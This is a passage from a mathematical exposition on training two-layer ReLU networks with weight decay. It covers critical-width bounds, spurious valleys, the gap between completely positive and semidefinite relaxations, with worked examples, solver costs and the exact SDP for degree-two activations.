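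The construction does not carry over directly to ReLU networks. Its width constraint limits the rank of the lifted matrix, but a ReLU network requires splitting that matrix into terms with non-negative activations, and there can be more of these terms than the rank. The size would also be a problem. For 25 training points with two inputs and five outputs, Λ has 57 rows, and applying the same second lifting to it would produce a matrix with 1 + 3 × 57² = 9,748 rows. For ReLU networks, the useful question is therefore how large m must be before F*_m equals F_CP.

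### An upper bound from the CP-rank

The factorisation lemma gave Prakhya and colleagues their bound on the critical width,

max{p, 2n² + n − 1}.

The first term is the largest rank that Λ can have, and the second is an upper bound on the CP-rank of its α and β block. Francesco Barioli and Abraham Berman proved that a completely positive matrix of rank r ≥ 2 has a CP-rank of at most r(r + 1)/2 − 1. The block has 2n rows, so its rank is at most 2n, and setting r = 2n gives 2n² + n − 1.

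For the two-point example, p is 6 and 2n² + n − 1 is 9, so the bound is 9, although the critical width is 2. The bound is loose because the lemma reproduces every entry of Λ, including the n × n table of products between activations on different training points. The loss depends only on the network's nc outputs and the total weight decay, and a proof that preserves only these quantities needs far fewer neurons.

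### A smaller bound from counting equations

We can prove the smaller bound by rescaling the neurons and then removing the redundant ones.

Multiplying a neuron's input weights by t > 0 and dividing its output weights by t leaves its output unchanged. The weight decay (γ/2)(t²‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/t²) is smallest when the two weight vectors have equal length, and its value is then γ‖u‖‖v‖. We can therefore describe neuron j by a size w_j = ‖u_j‖‖v_j‖, which is non-negative, and a pair of directions, which are unit vectors. Let G_j be the n × c matrix of outputs that a neuron of size 1 with these directions produces on the training points. The loss becomes

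‖Σ_j w_jG_j − Y‖² + γ Σ_j w_j.

We now fix the directions and vary only the sizes. Keeping every output fixed imposes nc linear equations on the sizes, and keeping their sum fixed imposes one more. If the network has more than nc + 1 neurons, there are more sizes than equations, so the sizes can move along some line without changing the outputs or the weight decay, and therefore without changing the loss. Since the sum stays fixed, some sizes shrink along that line. We follow it until one of them reaches zero, delete that neuron, and repeat until at most nc + 1 neurons remain.

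This is the argument behind Carathéodory's theorem, which states that a point in the convex hull of a set in N dimensions is an average of at most N + 1 points of the set. The argument shows that the critical width is at most nc + 1. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* proves the same bound using the dual problem and the related theorem of Helly. For one output, the bound is n + 1, which Pilanci and Ergen had already proved in 2020.

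We can let the weight decay decrease instead of keeping it fixed. With more than nc neurons, we can move the sizes along a line that preserves the outputs, choosing a direction in which their sum does not increase. At least one size still shrinks, so we can still delete a neuron. This lowers the bound by one, to nc. In the two-point example, the critical width is 2, which equals nc, so no smaller bound can hold for every dataset with two points and one output.

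The table compares the two published formulas on the seven datasets that Prakhya and colleagues use. On all seven, p is much smaller than 2n² + n − 1, so the CP-rank term determines the maximum.

| Dataset | n | c | 2n² + n − 1 | nc + 1 | Are 300 neurons certainly enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 5 | 1,274 | 126 | yes |
| Spiral | 60 | 3 | 7,259 | 181 | yes |
| Iris | 75 | 3 | 11,324 | 226 | yes |
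| Ionosphere | 175 | 2 | 61,424 | 351 | not settled |
| Pima Indians | 383 | 2 | 293,760 | 767 | not settled |
| Bank Notes | 685 | 2 | 939,134 | 1,371 | not settled |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 10 | 2,000,999 | 10,001 | not settled |

Both columns are upper bounds, so 300 neurons may be enough even where the entry is "not settled". Prakhya and colleagues write that the 300 neurons in their SGD runs are fewer than the critical width, which they say grows quadratically with the number of training points. This treats their upper bound as the critical width itself. For both datasets in their SGD comparison, Random and Spiral, nc + 1 is below 300, so that comparison has no width gap.

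### Many outputs

The formula nc + 1 is larger than 2n² + n − 1 when the number of outputs, c, exceeds about 2n + 1. In one experiment, Sahiner and colleagues fit 100 handwritten-digit images of 784 pixels each, so n = 100 and c = 784. Then nc + 1 is 78,401, while 2n² + n − 1 is 20,099.

A third bound, min{n², nc} neurons, improves on both. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) proves it for any loss that is lower semicontinuous in the network's output, a mild condition that the squared loss satisfies. In the digit example the bound is 10,000. The n² arises because the network's outputs on the n training points span a space of at most n dimensions. Projecting every output weight vector v_j onto that space leaves those outputs unchanged and lengthens none of the v_j. So at most n of the output dimensions matter, and n can replace c in the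 bound nc.

Prakhya and colleagues note that their bound and that of Shenouda and colleagues both grow with the square of the number of training points, n. The second bound does so only when the number of outputs, c, is at least n. All seven datasets in the table have fewer outputs than training points, so for them the second bound is nc, which grows linearly with n.

Even nc neurons are probably more than a network with several outputs needs, because weight decay favours neurons that feed every output. Suppose two neurons have the same input weights, with norm 1, and each feeds a different output with weight 1. Their combined size is 2. A single neuron with those input weights and output weights (1, 1) produces the same outputs with size √2. Shenouda and colleagues prove that merging neurons this way lowers the loss even when their input directions are only sufficiently close.

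Shenouda and colleagues extend their theorem to deeper networks. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that networks of bounded width also solve the minimum-norm fitting problems for a new family of deep function spaces. Whether its width bound can be improved is an open question.

### How many neurons do real problems need?

The critical width of a dataset, often written m*, is the number of neurons in the smallest optimal network. In the convex program of Pilanci and Ergen, m* is the smallest number of non-zero blocks of variables in an optimal solution. It can be far below the general bounds. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020) give an example in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* with three training points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and targets 1, 0 and 0. The bound n + 1 is 4, but the optimal solution has a single non-zero block, so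 one neuron is enough.

Larger experiments support the same conclusion. Kim and Pilanci report that m* is usually much smaller than n + 1 in practice. In a problem with 300 training points and 10 inputs, they kept only a random sample of the activation patterns in the convex program and found that about 30 neurons already brought the objective close to its best value. Sahiner and colleagues trained networks on 25 random points with five outputs, where nc + 1 is 126. None of their five SGD runs with 10 neurons reached the global optimum, which they had computed with a separate algorithm. With 50 neurons, the loss was nearly identical to the global optimum, so the width gap at 50 neurons must be close to zero. The failure at 10 neurons is weaker evidence about the width gap, since SGD may have missed the best 10-neuron network.

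We can also bound the width gap below the critical width. Take an optimal wide network, and let τ be the sum of its neuron sizes w_j. Draw m neurons from it at random, choosing neuron j with probability w_j/τ, and give each drawn neuron the size τ/m. The expected output equals the output of the wide network, and the weight decay is exactly the same. The randomness adds at most τ²R²/m to the expected squared loss, where R is the largest length that the activation vector max(0, Xu) can have for a unit vector u. At least one draw is no worse than the average, so

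F*_m − F_CP ≤ τ²R²/m.

Doubling the width halves this bound. In the two-point example, τ = 1.9 and R = 1, so the bound for one neuron is 3.61, four times the true gap of 0.9025. Shenouda and colleagues prove a related result for whole functions instead of training outputs. They show that the approximation error of a network with K neurons falls in proportion to 1/√K, whatever the number of inputs.

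### Being wide enough for gradient descent

A network can be wide enough to represent the optimum and still be hard to train. The critical width concerns only the lowest loss possible at that width. A separate threshold concerns whether descent can get trapped in the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the weights.

In the two-point example, the critical width is two neurons. Suppose that both neurons start with small positive input and output weights. Both are active only at x = 1, so the error at x = −1 does not affect the gradient. Together they learn to output 0.95 at x = 1, and training converges to a loss of 1.0975, the same as with a single neuron. The width gap is now zero, but the optimisation gap is 0.9025.

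Wang and colleagues prove that extra width removes a certain kind of trap in networks with one output. They call a region of the landscape a spurious valley if no continuous path leads from it to a global minimum without going uphill somewhere. There are none once

m ≥ n + 1 + m*.

Since m* is at most n + 1, a width of 2(n + 1) is always enough. The proof constructs the path in two stages. The first reduces the current network to at most n + 1 non-zero neurons without raising the loss, much as in the counting argument above. This leaves at least m* neurons at zero. The second stage puts an optimal network in those neurons, multiplying its weights by √t and the current network's weights by √(1 − t) as t goes from 0 to 1. Outputs and weight decay both change linearly in t, so the loss is convex in t. The network is optimal at t = 1, so the loss is lowest there and never rises on the way. In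 the lifted problem, the second stage is a straight line between two matrices.

Without weight decay, earlier work needed only m ≥ n for a similar result. With that many neurons, adjusting the output weights alone is usually enough to fit any targets. Weight decay rules out this shortcut by penalising large weights, which is why the width condition includes the term m*.

The theorem guarantees that a path exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. In the two-point example the threshold is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. If five neurons start with small positive weights, they all learn to fit x = 1, and the loss again settles at 1.0975. We can escape by merging the five neurons into one at constant loss and then growing one of the freed neurons with a negative input weight, which lowers the loss immediately. But the gradient is zero throughout the merging stage, so plain gradient descent does not move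 along it. Wang and colleagues show that above the threshold, all strict local minima are global. The stuck point is a local minimum, but it is not strict because it lies on a plateau.

They also show that the limit points of SGD are Clarke stationary points, which satisfy a version of the zero-gradient condition that allows for the kink in the ReLU. Every such point is the global optimum of a smaller convex program that includes only the activation patterns of the neurons in the trained network. The stuck run above reached the best solution for a network in which every neuron must be active on x = 1 and inactive on x = −1. The optimisation gap is therefore how much lower the loss could have been with the missing patterns. Width helps in practice because more neurons with random starting weights cover more patterns.

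Kim and Pilanci use this description to bound how bad a stationary point can be. They assume that the training inputs are Gaussian, that n is proportional to d, and that fewer than half of the randomly chosen initial activation patterns change during training. Then with high probability the final loss of a gradient method is at most C√(log 2n) times the minimum, for some constant C. The result does not exclude a large gap on a small dataset. A companion theorem on randomly sampled patterns requires at least 320(√(n/d) + 1)² log(n/δ) neurons, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For n = d = 300 and δ = 0.05 this is about 11,000 neurons, while n + 1 = 301 are enough to contain the optimum.

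Width also changes the shape of the set of optimal networks. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, show that this set undergoes a phase transition as the width changes, and they extend their results on its connectivity to networks with several outputs. The two-point example is a simple case. With two neurons there are exactly two optimal networks, which differ only in which neuron is assigned to which point, and no path of optimal networks joins them. With three neurons, the spare neuron can gradually replace either of the others, so the neurons can swap roles without the loss rising.

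### The parallel with low-rank semidefinite programs

The same two thresholds appear in semidefinite programming, where researchers have studied them in more detail. The Burer–Monteiro method saves memory by replacing the positive semidefinite matrix W with a product VVᵀ, where V has only q columns, and running a descent method on V. Each column corresponds to a neuron. The problem over V is non-convex, and q must be large enough both for an optimal W to be written as VVᵀ and for descent to reach one.

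By the Barvinok–Pataki bound, a semidefinite program with N linear constraints has an optimal solution of rank at most q whenever q(q + 1)/2 > N, so about √(2N) columns are enough to represent an optimal solution. The standard relaxation of Max-Cut, the graph-division problem from the previous section, has one constraint per vertex, so q = 20 is enough for 200 vertices. Some instances have an optimal solution of rank 1.

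Descent can need more columns than the rank of the solution. Waldspurger and Waters (2018), in *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization*, show that when the number of columns q is below about √(2N), descent can fail even if a rank-1 solution exists. For a non-negligible set of objectives, the factorised problem has points with zero gradient and no downward curvature that are not global minima. *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound* (2022) constructs an instance with a spurious local minimum above that bound. For Max-Cut-type programs with arbitrary objectives, the best guarantee that paper cites requires more than N/2 columns, or more than 100 for 200 vertices.

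Prakhya and colleagues ask whether completely positive programs have a bound comparable to the Barvinok–Pataki bound, and whether it would give the width a ReLU network needs to train well. For networks with one output, the threshold n + 1 + m* of Wang and colleagues is a partial answer. It grows linearly with the number of training points, whereas the Barvinok–Pataki bound grows with the square root of the number of constraints. This width is enough to remove spurious valleys, but the two-point example shows that gradient descent can still stall above it.

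## What does the semidefinite relaxation give up?

The program CP-NN is intractable only because it requires the 2n × 2n block of Λ on α and β to be completely positive. Prakhya and colleagues require the block only to be doubly non-negative. Their relaxation, SDP-NN, keeps the objective of CP-NN, the equation trace Λ_αβ + trace(MΛMᵀ) = 0 and the condition that Λ is positive semidefinite. The only other condition on the block is that it has no negative entries.

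Nonnegative entries are enough here because any diagonal block of a positive semidefinite matrix is itself positive semidefinite. Since the block also has no negative entries, neither trace in the equation can be negative, so both are zero. The relaxed Λ therefore still satisfies Xu = α − β, and α_iβ_i = 0 at every training point i, but it is no longer guaranteed to split into neurons.

In the example with one training point and γ = 0.1, dropping the sign condition reduces the lower bound from 0.0975 to 0.0736, because it allows the vector α = 1, β = −¼, u = ¾, which gets an activation of 1 from an input weight of only ¾. The loss is larger in network verification. Brown and colleagues removed the same condition from their program and got relative errors between 10² and 10⁴, according to *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026).

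Neither CP-NN nor SDP-NN contains the number of neurons m, so the cone gap F_CP − F_SDP is the same at every width. If the difference between gradient descent and the relaxation levels off as a network gets wider, the remaining difference is the cone gap plus any optimisation gap.

### A kernel chosen during training

Solving for the output weights first shows what the relaxation gains. We write A for Λ_αα, the n × n block of products between activations, U for Λ_uu, and B for the outputs Λ_αv.

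1. Fix A, U and B. Since Λ is positive semidefinite, the trace of Λ_vv is at least tr(BᵀA⁻¹B). The output weights v = BᵀA⁻¹α attain this value. (If A is singular, A⁻¹ becomes the pseudo-inverse.)
2. Minimise ‖B − Y‖² + (γ/2) tr(BᵀA⁻¹B) over B. The solution is B = A(A + (γ/2)I)⁻¹Y.
3. Substitute this back. The objective becomes

(γ/2) [ tr(Yᵀ(A + (γ/2)I)⁻¹Y) + tr U ].

The first term is the minimum of kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a kernel that the user ordinarily fixes in advance. Here the program also optimizes over the kernel, with tr U as the penalty. In the one-point example, A and U are both 0.95, and the formula gives 0.05 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.0975, as before. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* derives an objective of the same form, with a kernel built from one matrix per activation pattern.

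CP-NN and SDP-NN share this objective and differ only in the pairs (A, U) they allow. A network produces A = Σ_j max(0, Xu_j) max(0, Xu_j)ᵀ with penalty Σ_j ‖u_j‖². SDP-NN also allows kernels that no network can produce with the same penalty, and its minimum is lower when one of them fits the targets better.

### Activations as vectors

To find out which kernels these are, factor the relaxed matrix as Λ = EEᵀ, so that every entry of Λ is an inner product of two rows of E. Training point i has a row a_i for its α and a row b_i for its β, and input feature k has a row w_k. Let h_i be the combination Σ_k X_ik w_k. The constraints of SDP-NN then say that

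- a_i − b_i = h_i,
- a_i · b_i = 0,
- any two of the 2n vectors a_i and b_i have a non-negative inner product.

The price tr U is Σ_k ‖w_k‖².

If E comes from a network, each column is a neuron, and a_i lists the non-negative activations of all neurons on point i. Rotating all the rows together leaves Λ unchanged, so Λ comes from a network exactly when some rotation, in a space with enough dimensions, makes every coordinate of every a_i and b_i non-negative. Vectors with non-negative coordinates always have non-negative inner products, but vectors with non-negative inner products cannot always be rotated to have non-negative coordinates, which causes the cone gap.

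The first two constraints place a_i on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to h_i. In a network, a_i must equal h_i with its negative coordinates set to zero. In the relaxation, a_i can be anywhere on the sphere, as long as the pairwise condition holds.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang gave a similar geometric interpretation for verification in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). A reference vector represents the number 1, and the ReLU confines each activation vector to a spherical cap. Richard Zhang's *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows that the verification bound is tight if and only if all the optimal vectors lie along one line, because they must represent a single run of the network. The training relaxation can be tight even when its vectors spread over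 many dimensions, one per neuron, if some rotation makes all their coordinates non-negative.

### Two cases with no cone gap

There is no cone gap with one or two training points, because the two cones coincide for blocks of up to four rows. For n = 2, the zeros in the training block also allow a direct proof.

We can scale a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ to length 1 without affecting whether a suitable rotation exists. Since a₁ ⟂ b₁ and a₂ ⟂ b₂, the remaining inner products form a 2 × 2 matrix N, with rows for a₁ and b₁ and columns for a₂ and b₂. N has no negative entries. The matrix of all inner products is positive semidefinite, so the largest singular value s of N is at most 1. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, there are nonzero vectors x and y with no negative entries such that Ny = sx and Nᵀx = sy.

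Suppose all entries of x and y are positive. For each row i and column k, take a vector with √(N_ik y_k/x_i) in the position of row i, √(N_ik x_i/y_k) in the position of column k, and zeros elsewhere. The product of the two entries is N_ik, as required. Over all these vectors, the squares in each position sum to s, so adding one vector per position, with √(1 − s) there and zeros elsewhere, brings the diagonal up to 1. The block is therefore a sum of terms wwᵀ with non-negative w. If x or y contains a zero, N splits into smaller blocks and the same argument works on each.

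There is also no cone gap when the inputs have a single feature (d = 1), however many training points there are. Now h_i = x_i w for a single vector w. Take two points with positive inputs, and divide a_i and b_i by x_i to get a_i′ and b_i′. Both points satisfy a′ − b′ = w, so a_i′ − a_k′ = b_i′ − b_k′, and

‖a_i′ − a_k′‖² = (a_i′ − a_k′) · (b_i′ − b_k′) = −a_i′ · b_k′ − a_k′ · b_i′ ≤ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so a_i′ = a_k′. All positive inputs therefore share one pair of perpendicular vectors, P for the activations and Q for β. The same calculation with a and b exchanged shows that the activation vector of a negative input is a multiple of Q. An input of zero has a_i = b_i and a_i · b_i = 0, so its activation vector is zero. Every vector in the problem is thus a non-negative multiple of P or Q, and rotating P and Q onto two coordinate axes turns Λ into the matrix of a network.

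The d = 1 argument requires only that the inputs lie on one line through the origin, so it applies to each such line separately. If all the training points lie on two such lines, at most four directions remain, and the four-row case completes the proof. The proof doesn't cover a one-feature network with bias terms, because the added column of ones puts the points on different lines.

### Three points are enough for a gap

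In one example, three training points lie on the unit circle, 120 degrees apart, all with target 1. This problem has one more point and one more input feature than the exact cases allow.

For a unit vector u, the three inner products x_i·u add up to zero. If only one is positive, it is at most 1. If two are positive, their sum equals the absolute value of the third, which is also at most 1. By scaling, the activations of a neuron with input weights u_j add up to at most ‖u_j‖ over the three points. The sum s of the network's three outputs therefore satisfies s ≤ Σ_j ‖u_j‖|v_j| ≤ ½ Σ_j (‖u_j‖² + v_j²), so the weight decay is at least γs. The squared error is at least (3 − s)²/3, with equality when the outputs are equal. The minimum of (3 − s)²/3 + γs over s is 3γ − ¾γ² for γ up to 2. Three neurons, each pointing at one training point, attain this minimum, so F_CP is 0.2925 at γ = 0.1.

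The relaxation does better with vectors in three dimensions. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular, each with squared length ½, so that the price tr U is 1. The vectors h_i then lie in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, with squared length ½. Let e be a unit vector perpendicular to the plane, and set

a_i = ½(h_i + ‖h_i‖e) and b_i = ½(−h_i + ‖h_i‖e).

All six vectors make an angle of 45 degrees with e, and a_i and b_i lie on opposite sides of it. The inner product of any two is ¼(‖h_i‖‖h_k‖ ± h_i·h_k). This is never negative and is zero for a_i and b_i, so every constraint holds.

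The three a_i add up to a vector of length 3/(2√2), or about 1.061, while the activations of a network with the same penalty add up to a vector of length at most 1. In kernel terms, A has ¼ on the diagonal and 1/16 elsewhere, so its entries total 9/8, while the entries of a network's kernel at penalty 1 total at most 1.

No relaxed solution can make Σa_i longer than 1.061. Because the h_i sum to zero, Σa_i equals ½Σ(a_i + b_i), and because a_i and b_i are perpendicular, a_i + b_i has the same length as h_i. The length of Σa_i is therefore at most ½Σ‖h_i‖, which is at most 3/(2√2) ≈ 1.061. The relaxed weight decay is then at least γs/1.061 instead of γs, so we can repeat the network calculation with γ replaced by 0.943γ. At γ = 0.1 this gives F_SDP = 0.2762 and a cone gap of 0.0163.

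The relaxation here has the same effect as multiplying the weight penalty by 0.943, a reduction of 5.7 per cent. With five evenly spaced points the factor drops to 0.915, and as the number of points grows it tends to 2√2/π, or about 0.900. These datasets have one output, two features and constant targets, so a cone gap can occur even with simple data.

### Strong weight decay closes the gap

The formulas for the three-point problem also show how the cone gap depends on γ.

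| γ | F_CP | F_SDP | F_CP − F_SDP | F_SDP / F_CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0299 | 0.0282 | 0.0017 | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.2925 | 0.2762 | 0.0163 | 94.4% |
| 1 | 2.250 | 2.162 | 0.088 | 96.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.990 | 0.010 | 99.7% |
| 2.2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

At γ = 2 the best network has all its weights at zero, because any nonzero output would increase the weight decay penalty by more than it reduces the error. The relaxed solution becomes the zero matrix at γ ≈ 2.12, and from there on both programs have the value ‖Y‖² = 3.

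For every dataset, zero is optimal for both the training problem and its relaxation once γ is large enough. The dual problem in *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* implies that the zero network is optimal once γ/2 is at least the largest value of ‖Yᵀmax(0, Xu)‖ over unit vectors u. For the relaxation, zero is optimal once (γ/2)² is at least the largest value of tr(YᵀAY) over relaxed solutions with tr U = 1, which is finite because ‖a_i‖ ≤ ‖h_i‖. Both conditions hold when γ is at least twice the product of the largest singular values of X and Y.

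Prakhya and colleagues found higher approximation ratios at stronger weight decay in their experiments, and they suggest that regularisation smooths the optimisation landscape. In the table, the ratio rises without any gradient descent because both values approach ‖Y‖². A high ratio at large γ is therefore weak evidence about the ratio at small γ. The absolute gap in this problem is largest near γ = 1, rather than falling steadily as γ grows.

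### A five-by-five example

The three-point gap depends on how the α and β vectors fit together. With five or more points, the kernel A can be at fault by itself. *Exploiting ideal-sparsity in the generalized moment problem* (2022) lists several known matrices that are doubly non-negative but not completely positive, including

G = [1, 1, 0, 0, 1; 1, 2, 1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 2, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1, 2, 1; 1, 0, 0, 1, 3].

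If we arrange the five indices in a circle, G has entry 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. The Horn matrix has −1 for neighbours and 1 elsewhere. The entrywise product of the two matrices sums to 10 − 10 = 0, which is inconclusive. But multiplying row and column i of the Horn matrix by a positive number d_i keeps it copositive. With d = (5, 4, 3, 2, 1), the diagonal contributes 25 + 32 + 18 + 8 + 3 = 86 and the neighbours contribute −2 × (20 + 12 + 6 + 2 + 5) = −90. The total is −4, so G is not completely positive.

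We can build a training problem whose relaxed optimum is exactly this matrix. Take five inputs with five features, where input i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and five outputs with targets Y = G + 0.05 I. Let γ = 0.1. For these inputs the cheapest choice is β = 0, and then tr U = tr A. The objective from the kernel picture becomes

0.05 [ 20.25 + tr((G − A)(A + 0.05 I)⁻¹(G − A)) ].

The second term is zero when A = G and positive otherwise. The relaxation allows A = G, so F_SDP = 1.0125. A network needs a completely positive A. The cone of completely positive matrices is closed and excludes G, so the objective stays above 1.0125 by at least a fixed amount for networks of every width. With four inputs of this kind, A is 4 × 4 and there is no gap.

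### Tighter relaxations

Pablo Parrilo's sum-of-squares hierarchy replaces the doubly non-negative cone with a sequence of smaller cones. A matrix C is copositive when the polynomial Σ C_ij x_i²x_j² is never negative. Level r of the hierarchy contains the matrices for which this polynomial times (Σx_i²)^r is a sum of squares of polynomials, which a semidefinite program can check. The corresponding relaxation requires the entrywise products of the α and β block with any C in level r to have a non-negative sum. Level 0 consists of sums of a positive semidefinite matrix and an entrywise non-negative one, and its relaxation uses the doubly non-negative cone, so SDP-NN is essentially the lowest level.

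The Horn matrix is outside level 0 but inside level 1. *Copositive matrices, sums of squares and the stability number of a graph* (2023) collects what is known about higher levels. Every 5 × 5 copositive matrix belongs to some level, but no single level contains them all, because rescaling the rows and columns of any copositive matrix outside level 0 can move it out of a given level. For sizes 6 × 6 and larger, some copositive matrices are outside every level. With three or more points, a training block has at least six rows, so we can't expect a fixed level to be exact.

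The optimal values still converge to F_CP when γ > 0. The levels together contain the whole interior of the copositive cone, as Štrekelj and Zalar recall, and weight decay keeps the relevant matrices bounded. But level 0 needs only one positive semidefinite matrix of order 2n, while level 1 needs 2n of them. That is 50 matrices of order 50 for 25 data points, and 2,000 matrices of order 2,000 for 1,000 points. Prakhya and colleagues consider the higher levels impractical and do not test them.

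Zeros in the matrix can reduce the computation a hierarchy needs. *Exploiting ideal-sparsity* tests a related hierarchy that bounds the CP-rank, in a sparse version that uses the positions of the zeros and a dense version that doesn't. The sparse version proved at its first level that G is not completely positive, whereas the dense version needed its second level with all the optional constraints. The training block always contains zeros, since α_iβ_i = 0 for every point.

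Another approach adds single inequalities, called cuts, that every completely positive matrix satisfies and the current solution violates. *The Difference Between 5×5 Doubly Nonnegative and Completely Positive Matrices* (2008) describes all extreme 5 × 5 doubly non-negative matrices, including those that are not completely positive. *Separating Doubly Nonnegative and Completely Positive Matrices* (2010) gives two ways to construct a cut for a 5 × 5 matrix and a generalisation to larger matrices with block structure.

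In the three-point problem, one cut closes the cone gap. Every network satisfies Σ_ik A_ik ≤ tr U, because the activations of a neuron add up to at most ‖u‖. Adding this inequality to SDP-NN rules out the umbrella and raises the bound from 0.2762 to 0.2925. More generally, for any problem with one output, there is a weighting z of the training points for which the single cut zᵀAz ≤ ρ² tr U closes the cone gap, where ρ is the maximum of |zᵀmax(0, Xu)| over unit vectors u. Computing ρ is the search that Wang and Pilanci showed to be hard in general, but it is easy with two features because there are few activation patterns to check.

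Level 0 does better in verification. Zhang and colleagues tested it on small ReLU networks with random weights, 100 for each architecture, and compared the bounds with exact ones from integer programming. This doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, while the standard semidefinite relaxation without the sign conditions got looser as the networks grew. They leave open whether this holds for larger, trained networks. The results are also limited evidence about training, where the unknowns are the weights and the three-point problem already has a gap.

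### What the relaxation costs

SDP-NN has p² variables, and Prakhya and colleagues list these sizes:

| Dataset | Training points | p | Variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 57 | 3,249 | 8,999 |
| Spiral | 60 | 125 | 15,625 | 45,651 |
| Iris | 75 | 157 | 24,649 | 71,799 |
| Ionosphere | 175 | 386 | 148,996 | 420,493 |
| Pima Indians | 383 | 776 | 602,176 | 1,791,109 |
| Bank Notes | 685 | 1,376 | 1,893,376 | 5,663,653 |
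| MNIST | 1,000 | 2,030 | 4,120,900 | 12,743,300 |

In the first six rows, the number of constraints is 2p² + 4n² + 1, where 4n² come from the sign conditions and 1 from the trace equation. For MNIST, this formula gives 12,241,801, about half a million fewer than the published figure.

An interior-point method with an N × N matrix and K constraints needs on the order of N³ + K²N² + K³ operations per step, and about log(1/ε) steps for accuracy ε. It also typically works with a K × K matrix, which takes about 650 megabytes to store in full for Random and 1,300 terabytes for MNIST. The machine used in the experiments had 192 gigabytes. Prakhya and colleagues therefore chose a solver based on problem size, using either the interior-point solver MOSEK or the Splitting Cone Solver (SCS), a first-order method that needs less computation per step.

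First-order methods have limits too. According to *A low-rank augmented Lagrangian method for doubly nonnegative relaxations* (2025), these solvers handle doubly non-negative programs effectively up to order 2,000 or so, but orders of 3,000 and above remain very difficult. The most computationally demanding part is a full eigenvalue decomposition at every step. With 1,000 images, the MNIST problem has order 2,030, which is already at the edge of that range.

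Because Xu = α − β holds in every admissible Λ, we can reduce the size of the problem by replacing β with α − Xu throughout, which leaves a matrix on α, u and v only. Its order is n + d + c, or 1,030 for MNIST and 32 for Random, and the sign conditions become linear inequalities in its entries. The substitution also removes a numerical difficulty. SDP-NN as written admits no positive definite Λ, because trace(MΛMᵀ) would then be positive rather than zero, and interior-point methods are less reliable without such a point.

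Zhang and colleagues avoided such large matrices by applying the Burer–Monteiro method to the doubly non-negative relaxation in verification. They recovered the global optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of queries, depending on the architecture, using factors with only two columns. On a separate family of toy networks, MOSEK ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, while the factored version's solving time grew much more slowly.

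The solver for a factored training program may also stop above F_SDP, so its value is not a lower bound on the training loss until a certificate proves it optimal. The sign conditions make certificates harder to find because they allow many valid sets of dual multipliers, and a solver returns only one. Zhang and colleagues search all of these sets for one that works, but their search is itself a semidefinite program of the same order as the original. Training would also need more columns than verification, at least as many as the rank of the best Λ.

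## Why is there no gap for degree-two activations?

The cone gap disappears if we replace the ReLU with a polynomial of degree two. The training problem still contains products of input and output weights and is still non-convex, but a semidefinite program finds its exact minimum. Bartan and Pilanci proved this for every degree-two activation and every convex loss in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* (2021; journal version in *Mathematical Programming*, 2025). Their result depends on the regulariser, because the same problem is NP-hard with ordinary weight decay.

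### Squared neurons

The simplest case is the square activation, where a network with one output computes f(x) = Σ_j v_j (x·u_j)². Since (x·u)² = xᵀuuᵀx, we can write

f(x) = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ_j v_j u_ju_jᵀ.

The outputs are linear in the d × d matrix Q, and Q can be any symmetric matrix, because its eigenvectors can serve as input weights and its eigenvalues as output weights. Neurons with positive output weights add up to a positive semidefinite matrix, and every positive semidefinite matrix is such a sum. In the ReLU program, the vectors in the sum must also be non-negative, so that program needs the completely positive cone. With degree-two activations, the vectors can have any signs, so the positive semidefinite cone is exact and no relaxation is needed.

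The regulariser also has to be a convex function of Q. Bartan and Pilanci give every u_j length 1 and charge γ Σ_j |v_j|. A single neuron v uuᵀ then costs γ times the sum of the absolute values of its matrix's eigenvalues. That sum is a norm, called the nuclear norm, so by the triangle inequality no set of neurons can produce Q for less than γ times the nuclear norm of Q. The eigenvector construction achieves this cost. With the squared loss, training is therefore the same problem as minimising

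Σ_i (x_iᵀQx_i − y_i)² + γ‖Q‖_*

over symmetric matrices, where ‖Q‖_* is the nuclear norm. Writing Q as the difference of two positive semidefinite matrices turns this into an SDP. An optimal network needs only as many neurons as the rank of the best Q, which is at most d.

The three training points from the previous section, 120 degrees apart on the unit circle with target 1, produce a gap for the ReLU relaxation but not for the degree-two relaxation. For these points Σx_ix_iᵀ is 3/2 times the identity, so the outputs add up to (3/2) tr Q. If that total is s, the nuclear norm is at least 2s/3 and the loss is at least (3 − s)²/3 + 2γs/3. At γ = 0.1 the minimum of this bound is 0.1967, at s = 2.9. The matrix Q = 0.967 I attains this value in the SDP, and a network with two neurons along the coordinate axes, each with output weight 0.967, attains it too.

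### The program for a general degree-two activation

Let the activation be σ(t) = a₂t² + a₁t + a₀. Lifting each neuron separately, with its own matrix U_j in place of u_ju_jᵀ, doesn't work. The products U_jv_j remain, so the problem is still non-convex, and the number of variables grows with the width. Bartan and Pilanci instead add up the neurons first, as CP-NN does for ReLU networks. For the neurons with positive output weights, define the (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix

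Z = Σ_j v_j (u_j, 1)(u_j, 1)ᵀ = [A, b; bᵀ, t].

So A is Σ v_ju_ju_jᵀ, b is Σ v_ju_j, and t is Σ v_j. Since every u_j has length 1, the trace of A equals t. A second matrix Z′, with blocks A′, b′ and t′, does the same for the neurons with negative output weights, using |v_j|. The program is then:

- minimise the loss of the outputs plus γ(t + t′),
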